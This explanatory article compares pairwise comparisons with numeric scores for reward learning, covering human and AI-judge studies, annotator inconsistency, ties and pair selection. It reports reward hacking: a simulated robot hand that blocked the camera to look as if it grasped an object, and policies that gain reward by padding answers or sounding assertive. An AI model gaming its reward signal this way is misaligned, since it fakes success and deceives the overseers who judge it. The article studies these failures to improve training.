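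In all seven tasks, people made fewer errors and took less time when they compared two items directly than when they gave each item a number. People who typed in distances between cities did hardly better at ordering those distances than if they had guessed, which would produce 50% errors. The difference was small for spelling, where people have to find the mistakes either way.

The extra errors must come from inconsistency within each person's answers, not from differences between people's scales. The researchers compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers, and someone who overestimates every distance by half still puts the distances in the right order. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare things by scoring them first, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

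Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, re-tested the data from every task except the circles, using a test that doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry model or anything like it. They pooled 2,017 direct comparisons with 1,671 comparisons derived from numbers, then repeatedly shuffled which answers belonged to which format. Shuffling produced a difference as large as the real one about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003), so the two formats produce different answers, although this test can't show which are more accurate. The test also treats all the answers as independent, but each person gave several, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

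### How accurate comparisons need to be

Comparisons have fewer errors per answer than scores but also contain less detail, so the error rate alone doesn't determine which format to use. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about this trade-off.

Suppose people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ_c. Every item gets n/d scores, and averaging them leaves a mean squared error of

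$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

With 10 items and 100 scores, this is a tenth of the squared error of a single score. For comparisons, the theorem uses Thurstone's model, where σ_o is the standard deviation of the random error in the difference between two items. The best achievable error is dσ_o²/n multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Doubling the number of answers halves the error in both formats. So once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, which format is better depends on the noise in each answer and not on how many more are collected. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to a broader family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

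Comparisons are better when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail, but the 2014 theorem doesn't establish how low that is. Its upper limit on the factor for comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower limit.

A threshold is easier to work out when there are many items of almost equal quality. The winner of a comparison then carries about 64% as much information as the noisy difference itself would, but each comparison provides information about two items. One comparison is therefore more informative than one score if the error in comparisons, σ_o, is below about 1.13 times the error in scores, σ_c. If people compared items by silently scoring both, the two scoring errors would combine to give a σ_o of 1.41σ_c, and it would be better to ask for the scores. Comparisons are better if judging two items together removes at least a fifth of that combined error. They lose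 more detail when items are so far apart that everyone names the same winner.

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each format recovered the true values. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly picked five people at random from each format and estimated the values from their answers. They then rescaled the estimates so that the highest was 1 and the lowest was −1, which sets the zero point and scale that comparisons leave undetermined.

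Estimates of the distances between cities had a squared error of 0.168 when they came from people's comparisons and 0.330 when people stated the distances directly as scores. For piano notes, the errors were 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, and for spelling they were 0.358 and 0.350. Both of these differences are small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. The researchers advise trying both formats on a few items with known values and measuring the noise before choosing.

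The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare all the landscapes with each other and all the portraits with each other, but only one landscape with one portrait, that single pair provides the only information about how the two groups relate. For a fixed number of answers, the limit on the total squared error then grows with the cube of the number of items. It grows with the square if people compare every pair equally often.

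### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

In the Mechanical Turk experiments, different people used the two formats, and few of them would have had any expertise. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. There were 50 paintings in each of three categories, and five experts per category judged them on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate each level. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed.

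The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured how well the five experts' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Even with reference paintings to look at, the experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

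The paper gives three different counts of how often comparison did better than rating across the 15 combinations of category and aspect. The main text gives 14, with a negligible reversal for brush technique in figure paintings. An appendix gives all 15, but it calculates the gap against a reference built from the ratings, and its average gap is more than twice as large, so the two counts don't measure the same thing.

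The third count, 12, comes from the closest like-for-like test and is the safest of the three to rely on. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when the verdicts came from their ratings.

The other two counts are based on very different amounts of work. For each aspect, an expert gave 50 ratings but 612 comparisons, and a ranking based on more answers is steadier. In total, the ratings took about 7 hours of expert time and the comparisons took about 108.

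A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Collecting those three sets of ratings would take about an hour and a half, while collecting one expert's comparisons would take about seven hours. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable because they are measured against different panels, but the results suggest that ratings can be a better use of scarce expert time. On Mechanical Turk, comparing was faster, partly because each person made only about seven comparisons.

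The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them, which may have helped. There is also no correct answer to check them against, so they could agree more when comparing either because they see quality more clearly or because they share a bias that side-by-side viewing brings out.

The experts compared paintings only within a category, so their comparisons don't show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the ratings to put all the paintings on a common 1–5 scale. They fixed points on the scale with paintings on which the ratings agreed, then placed the other paintings between those points mainly according to the comparisons.

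The same person's answers in the two formats can also contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues cite *Peering through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) as finding that ratings and rankings from the same annotators disagree on a substantial fraction of items. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as finding such inconsistencies in both human and AI annotators. Two reward models could therefore learn different preferences from the same judges if one were trained on their ratings and the other on their rankings.

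### AI judges and irrelevant features

Tripathi and colleagues tested how much AI judges are swayed in each format by features they were instructed to ignore. They used four openly available Llama and Qwen models, all released in 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The judges either picked the better of two responses, with ties allowed, or scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and combined the results.

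In one experiment, after a judge had shown a preference between two responses, another model rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewriting model was told to leave the facts, including any mistakes, unchanged. The judge then assessed the pair again. On average, its preference flipped in 35% of cases when it compared the responses and in 9% when it scored each one. The result was similar for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting.

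A flip isn't necessarily a mistake. The questions were open-ended and had no known right answer, so the judge's original preference may have been wrong. The rewriting may also have improved some responses in ways a judge should notice.

A second experiment used a task with a right answer. Each prompt gave three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to assess only whether a response followed the instructions, so when both responses followed all three, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges who compared the two responses declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of these cases, while judges who scored each one gave identical scores in 85% to 93%.

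The researchers then paired a response that followed every instruction with one that broke one, two or three of them. In both formats, the two larger judges could usually tell which was better. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, scores stayed about as accurate, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the worse response broke only one or two instructions.

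These results favour scoring, but the same paper also shows that a score-based ranking can be wrong even when it is hard to manipulate. Tripathi and colleagues used both formats to rank six language models and then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed much less. However, the scores had placed GPT-4 among the three lowest models before the change, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

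### AI judges and simulated landings

Yu found the opposite advantage with newer judges. Besides training agents on comparisons, Yu tested how accurately two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, could assess attempts at LunarLander, the simulated spacecraft task. The judges read 2,046 short descriptions, each covering an attempt from some point onwards. The descriptions included physical measurements, engine use and the outcome, but not the game score. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two at a time, or ranked a whole group. Yu checked how they ordered each pair against the hidden game score, counting a tie as half right.

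| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Comparing two | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Ranking the group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |

Comparing and ranking were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring. The stronger judge was slightly better at ranking but slightly worse at scoring, because it used so little of the scale. It gave nearly half of the descriptions either a 9 (731 descriptions) or a 0 (274). In its rankings, fewer than 3% of pairs were tied.

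Tied scores account for much of the gap. Among pairs with different scores, the scores give the right order about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. That is still below the accuracy of comparisons over all pairs, even though these pairs should be easier.

All these accuracies look low, partly because the judges' standards differed from the game's. When one craft crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked the pair correctly every time, but when one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the game only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the game gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges had been asked for a craft that came to rest on the pad, with no mention of the engines, so they could reasonably treat the two outcomes as similar.

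Yu tested only one task and two judges from the same family. But unlike the flip rates, these figures come from checking the judges against an outside standard.

### Close pairs and clear differences

Two recent studies suggest that which pairs the errors fall on matters more than how many errors there are. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had AI judges compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted how often the verdicts conflicted. Each question had six answers, which came from six models of very different ability in an easy set and from a single model in a hard set. The judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set, where even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of pairs. The researchers also report serious reliability problems with scoring.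 People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the gap between the two items' scores. Either verdict therefore fits the model almost equally well when the gap is 0.1, while a wrong verdict is strong evidence against the correct ranking when the gap is 3.

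One experiment tested six small AI judges on two sets of 200 texts that people had already ranked or graded. One set was school reading passages, judged for how easy they were to understand, and the other was student essays. On the passages, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 22% of pairs overall, and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts had similar correlations with the human ranking, 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

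Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, the accuracy of the final ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.56 with consistency overall, and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. The two lower correlations were not statistically significant, but with only 12 data points, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

Feng and colleagues found that their consistency measure closely tracks judges' accuracy on two established tests. For one of those tests, which contains large differences in quality, they measured consistency on their easy set. Brocai and Becker also find that consistency is informative when the differences are large, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

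### Does comparing magnify every difference?

One way to reconcile Tripathi's results with Yu's is to suppose that seeing two items together makes every difference between them stand out, relevant or not. Comparing would then help judges when the items differ mainly in quality and mislead them when the items differ mainly in style.

Much of the evidence fits. The circles on Mechanical Turk differed mainly in size, the property people had to judge. Yu's descriptions consisted of measurements and outcomes and varied little in style, so there was little to distract a judge. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added a difference in style, which distorted comparisons most when the real difference was small enough for style to outweigh it.

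Yu found that comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the difference in quality was clear, but that every format was close to chance on near-ties. This is evidence against the idea that comparing magnifies small differences. If it did, its advantage would be greatest on close pairs. Comparing did better in that experiment mainly because judges who scored landings gave the same 9 to very different ones.

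The same lumping of responses could make scores look robust. A judge that gives almost every competent response a 7 will give two equally good responses the same score, and an assertive tone won't change its scores, even if it hasn't assessed either response carefully. Such a judge would probably also rank models poorly, which might explain GPT-4's low position. But lumping can't explain all of Tripathi's results, because the scores still separated responses that followed every instruction from responses that broke some.

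How clearly the judge understood what a score meant may explain the rest. In the formatting task, the judge could check a short list of instructions and score the response by how many it followed. Yu's judges had a goal to assess against, but no similar guide to what separated a 6 from a 9. Feng and colleagues offer some evidence that a clear standard matters. They attribute much of the inconsistency in AI judging to judges applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge wrote out its own criteria first, contradictions between the two orders fell by 16%.

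None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would have the same judge both compare and score responses to open-ended questions, with the quality of the responses known and varied separately from their style. Tripathi and colleagues came closest, but only with formatting rules. The two groups also used judge models from different generations, so some of the disagreement between their results may come from the models rather than from whether they compared or scored responses.

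For training, the kind of error matters as much as the error rate. A preference for assertive wording doesn't average out the way random mistakes on near-ties or a preference for whichever response came first would, because the policy controls the wording. A policy's responses to one prompt are often close in quality, like those in Feng's hard set. If the assertive ones win more often than they should, training will make the policy more assertive, whether or not its answers improve.

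## Problems in collecting comparisons from people

In experiments on human judgment, researchers choose the pairs and the question in advance. People training an agent have to make those choices thousands of times, and each choice affects the fitted reward even if every annotator answers honestly.

### What to show

Some early methods asked people to compare an agent's whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that each of these comparisons would have taken about ten times as much human time as comparing two of their short clips, which took contractors three to five seconds.

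Two clips almost never start from the same situation, so one may show an agent that is winning comfortably and the other an agent that is about to lose. The contractors were instructed to judge only what the clips showed. They were to treat a clip that began after the character had died as average play, and one that might contain a frame of the death as definitely bad.

The instructions given to contractors help shape the reward. In one task, a robot arm had to stay close to a dot, and the instructions told contractors to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance over one that was near for part of the clip and far for the rest. Suppose one two-step clip has distances of 0 and 2, and another has distances of 1 and 1. A reward equal to the negative distance gives both clips a total of −2. A reward equal to the negative squared distance gives them −4 and −2, which ranks the second clip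 higher, as the instructions require. The contractors' answers therefore pushed the reward model towards the squared form because of a rule chosen by whoever wrote the instructions.

Long texts take more time to compare, but each choice still gives at most one bit of information. At 250 words a minute, someone needs four minutes to read two 500-word answers, about sixty times as long as a contractor spent on two clips. Comparing excerpts instead doesn't help much, because the quality of a paragraph in a report may depend on one ten pages earlier. Conversations have the same problem, and according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, developers of language models have not yet widely included multi-turn interactions in this kind of training.

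### Which answers to allow

The contractors could pick a clip, call a tie, or say that they couldn't tell. Leaving out the tie option or discarding the ties changes the learned reward.

The same opinions can produce different reward gaps depending on how the developer handles ties. Suppose 100 people compare two responses. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B and sixty see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, A wins by 3 to 1, and the reward gap in a Bradley–Terry model is 1.10. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A wins by 60 to 40 and the gap is 0.41. Forcing everyone to choose also gives 0.41 if the sixty split evenly. Dropping the ties therefore makes the gap 2.7 times as large.

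Ties are useful because they train the reward model to give two clips equal total reward, which stops it from rewarding movements that don't matter. The simulated judge recorded many ties in games where points are rare, since both clips often contained none. Christiano and colleagues say ties still provide significant information if they aren't too common.

People differ a lot in how readily they call a tie. Zhao and colleagues found that tie rates among experts comparing Chinese paintings ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and that the experts who called more ties agreed less with the group. They suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. It's also possible that experts who were less sure of their judgement called more ties and judged less well.

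Answers of "can't tell" are not used to train the reward model. Because people give them for clips that are hard to judge, rather than at random, the training data underrepresents those clips. In the pendulum task, the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. If the contractors had skipped every such pair, the model's reward for an off-screen pendulum would have been a guess. Their instructions partly prevented this by telling them to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one where they couldn't see it.

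Graded answers record more of an annotator's judgment than a simple choice between two responses. For Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, annotators marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers then merged the top two grades and discarded everything else. The paper instead gives each grade a number z between 0 and 1. It keeps the usual loss but counts each answer as a fraction z of a vote for one response and 1 − z for the other. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two predicted rewards is ln(z/(1−z)). A plain win has z = 1 and no finite best gap, which is the scale problem described earlier. "Slightly better" with z = 0.75 has a best gap of 1.10, and a tie with z = 0.5 has a best gap of zero.

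The developer still has to decide that "slightly better" means 0.75. Liu and colleagues would tell annotators to use that label when they think 75% of the population would prefer the response. If the labels are right on average, as they assume, unlimited data would give the same reward whichever set of labels people used, but finer labels are less noisy. For example, if 80% of people prefer a response, forced choices produce 80% ones and 20% zeros, with a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, the same average can come from 60% ones and 40% halves, with a variance of 0.06.

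In the experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, and including a certain proportion of ties also helped. One of the four sets of labels consisted of the exact population probabilities, which no annotator knows, so these results depend on people using the labels as the theory assumes, and they may not. Someone comparing two texts that differ only by a spelling mistake will probably call the correct one "slightly better", although nearly everyone would prefer it. If 95% would, the reward gap between the texts should be 2.94, but the label sets it at 1.10.

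### Which pairs to ask about

N clips form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 100 clips form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 clips form 499,500. Most of these comparisons are redundant, because a judge who never made mistakes could sort 100 clips with fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which their three reward networks disagreed. If the networks put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three put it at 50%, the person may be equally likely to choose either clip, and the answer would add little information. The researchers call this method a crude approximation to the ideal of choosing the question whose answer is expected to be most useful.

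This rule sometimes did worse than random choice, plausibly because the networks also disagree about odd behaviour that the agent will soon abandon, so answers about it are wasted. A more recent method, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), chooses pairs using a score that rises with both the predicted reward and the reward networks' uncertainty. It searches all the stored clips instead of a small random batch. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system learned from less experience, on average, than the earlier methods used for comparison. But it also plans ahead with a learned model of its surroundings, so the better choice of pairs may explain only part of the improvement. A program that read the true reward answered the questions, so none of them confused the judge.

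In the theory by Pukdee and colleagues, how much a model can learn from a set of pairs depends partly on the margin, the true gap between two items' scores. If the gap is 0.5 and the model's estimate of it is off by 0.3, the model still gets the order right, but if the gap is 0.2, the same error can reverse the order.

The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the items together. If people compare four clips in a chain (A with B, B with C, and C with D), all the evidence about how A compares with D is indirect and comes through B and C. Comparing all six pairs equally often gives direct evidence about each pair. In this simple setting, connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often each pair appears. It is 0.20 for the chain and 0.67 for all six pairs. The upper limit on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity,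 so for the same number of answers it is 3.4 times as high for the chain.

Their result for accuracy combines the two. For any gap k,

$$\text{share of pairs ordered correctly} \;\ge\; \Pr(|\Delta^*| \ge k) - \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

Here Δ* is the true gap, λ is connectivity, D is a constant, and C depends on how flexible the model is and shrinks as answers accumulate. Large gaps raise the first term, and good connectivity reduces the amount subtracted.

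In a test with 16 synthetic items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the losing item in each pair tended to be. Connectivity fell both when the losers were nearly all bad and when they were nearly all good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the gaps between scores were large enough to learn the ordering.

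They also measured both quantities for the four reward models mentioned earlier, each trained on a different public dataset:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 75% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82% |

SHP had the smallest margin but did better than two datasets with larger margins, which fits the idea that its pairs covered the test questions better. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test questions came from it. Developers also can't easily use the margin to plan a project, because it depends on the preferences they are trying to learn.

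Another way to save questions is to have the judge rank several items at once. Ranking three, four or five items settles three, six or ten pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best item left. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking three items in that order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$$

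Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained simulated robot arms this way, with an AI model ranking images of the arm's progress. Their best Plackett–Luce setting reached an average success rate of 86%. On each of the three tasks, at least one ranking size matched or beat the other methods, but reporting the best of three sizes makes a favorable result for rankings more likely. Rankings may help less when people do the judging. Katkuri and colleagues note that people can struggle to rank several items when the differences are subtle, and that this is one reason projects with human judges have mostly used pairs.

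### How far people agree

Agreement rates depend on whom a project hires. In OpenAI's early work on language models, annotators were supposed to reproduce the researchers' judgement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). For a 2019 project, the researchers supplied about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. The 2020 project on summaries defined a good summary as one the researchers considered good. For InstructGPT, the 2022 assistant project, the researchers usually turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and checked how applicants ranked responses.

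High agreement in such a project partly reflects which annotators were hired. Agreement of 75% is also weaker than it sounds. If two annotators each match the researchers on 75% of questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other only 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Labellers in more recent projects still disagree a lot. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers, for example, agreed only about 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that even among experts comparing paintings, the correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92.

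Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Their agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but asking the same person twice can help. Suppose each annotator has a settled preference on every pair and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Each will then repeat their own answers 82% of the time, and two people with identical preferences will also agree 82% of the time. If two annotators agree only 65% of the time, mistakes can't explain all of the disagreement. With this error rate, they would have to want different things on about 27% of the pairs.

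Few projects collect the repeated answers that this calculation needs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, whose annotators gave ratings from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons. The researchers found pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

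The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of all pairs. The more inconsistent half of the annotators must therefore have supplied at most about a third of the pairs. Many of the individual rates are probably based on very few pairs.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers sorted these cases by the most likely cause:

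| Cause | Example | Share of cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Failure of the task or of attention | A response that repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
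| Real but unsettled opinion | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

These shares cover only cases where the ratings had already moved by 15 points or more, so they don't show how often annotators lack an opinion. The sorting also relies on the researchers' view of which content could support an opinion. Still, it makes sense to treat the cases differently, because a reward model may learn about the considerations on each side from both ratings of a contested answer, but it can learn nothing about values from three ratings of a greeting.

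Annotators may each answer consistently but interpret the question differently. One person might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question can't detect this. Detecting it requires asking annotators how they understood the instructions, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items. Clearer instructions can resolve disagreement caused by the wording, but if annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

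Discarding inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

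Annotators' opinions can also change during a project. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the new ratings agreed moderately with the earlier ones (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most changes were by a single grade. The paper attributes them to the annotator becoming more critical and better at spotting errors. If so, the later ratings may be better.

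### What sways an answer

Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a question can change the answer. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar effect in PluriHarms. On prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

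Position on the screen may matter too. Each expert in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the painting labelled A more often than not, at rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. That could be due to a bias towards one position or to the way the pairs were put together.

Annotators may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. This might improve the system's behaviour, but the answers no longer record what those people would choose for themselves.

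When people compare chatbot responses, their choices may be swayed by length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. An annotator who can't check a medical claim in the time available has to judge mostly by how the answer sounds, and a long, confident answer can seem well researched. Annotators may also find a response more convincing when it matches their own opinion. In one experiment, AI judges were swayed when responses were rewritten to sound more assertive, but the experiment didn't measure how strongly people react.

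A reward model can learn to favour length even if no annotator does. Suppose annotators prefer thorough answers, and the more thorough answer in each pair is also the longer one. A model that only counts words will then fit every comparison. The policy can raise its reward by padding its answers, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. The developer needs pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough.

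### What the judge cannot see

Judges make some mistakes because they can't see everything they need to know on the screen. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having a person compare videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

From one fixed camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand grasping it. In one case, the person comparing clips preferred those that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to score that appearance highly. The policy then learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which was easier than grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, because the person was accurately reporting what was visible. A hand-written score could have avoided the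 error by checking the object's position in the simulator, which the person couldn't determine from the clips.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Its account gives no success rates before or after the change. The lines helped with a problem someone had already noticed, but they wouldn't help with a fault hidden in some other way, such as a grip too weak to lift the object.

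### Training annotators and asking for reasons

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people compare the total reward in two clips, but evidence from the delivery game suggested that people judge by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best play. One option is to change the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. They taught participants the game's rewards so that everyone had the same goal, then tried to influence how participants used those rewards to compare routes.

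The first experiment displayed each route's total reward or its regret next to the clips. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their answers moved towards whichever measure they saw. The rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal play more often at almost every dataset size. Displaying these numbers isn't feasible in practice, because calculating either one requires the reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

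The second experiment taught people to work out one of the two measures for themselves, with examples and feedback. Each group had ten participants, who compared 50 pairs each. Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended model significantly better. The effect on the learned reward was mixed:

| Participants learned to judge by | Answers fit the intended model better | Learned reward | Answers fit better in a new game |
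|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Yes | Comparatively poor | Yes |
| Regret | Yes | Better than without training | No |

So people who correctly followed the total-reward rule didn't produce a good reward function. This may be because total rewards are ambiguous, as described earlier. Regret avoids that ambiguity but is harder for people to calculate. In the last column, participants trained on the delivery game and then had to learn a new game about a spaceship. Those using regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

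Changing only the question on the screen takes much less work. It also moved people's answers towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. All of these methods leave annotators free to decide what they want, but the developer must know which rule the learning algorithm needs, and people may apply that rule badly to a task they don't understand.

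Another problem is that a reward model can give credit to the wrong feature, which asking annotators for their reasons helps address. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can fit all the answers by rewarding red, and it will then score a small red box above a large blue one. If the annotator adds "because it picks up the large box", the model can use that reason to distinguish size from color.

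Their method turns each clip into a vector of numbers, φ, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another vector, ψ. It then splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training requires the contribution from φ∥ to predict the person's choice by itself. One version of the method also pushes the contributions from φ⊥ to be equal for the two clips, so colour can't explain why the person chose the large box. A looser version, suited to tasks where several things matter at once, allows them to differ but encourages the stated reason to account for more of the difference.

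Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, including one test where the colours of the large and small objects swapped after training. In the best cases, the reward models were 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, and policies trained with them did twice as well on new tasks. The method relies on the stated reason being the real one. An annotator who preferred an answer for its confident tone might sincerely say that it was more accurate, and the model would then learn to treat whatever distinguished the confident answers as a sign of accuracy.

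## Training on tasks that no explicit rule can score

Comparisons suit tasks without a score because they require only recognition, and people can recognise many things they can't define. Most people can say which of two jumps looks more like a backflip, but few could describe a backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds. A reward model trained on a modest number of these judgements can then score behaviour that nobody watched. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, likewise says the method exists because many objectives are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward.

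Learning from preferences works only if the judge can tell which of two results is better. Yu's AI judge picked the better of two nearly equal spacecraft crashes only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing, and the agents it trained rarely learned to land. The person who watched a robot hand hide an object from the camera couldn't tell a real grasp from a fake one. A judge also can't compare two proofs without understanding them.

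For some tasks, recognizing a good result is harder than defining one. People on Mechanical Turk who compared two paragraphs for spelling mistakes were wrong 40% of the time, though a program with a dictionary could have counted most of the mistakes.

### The backflip

The best-known example is from 2017 and uses Hopper, a simulated robot that moves in two dimensions. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for a later version of the simulation, the robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot, with a motor at each of the three joints. OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function to make it flip backwards:

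$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

| Term | How the program calculates it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | Minus the torso's angular velocity | Speed of backward rotation |
| height | Height of the torso | How high the robot is |
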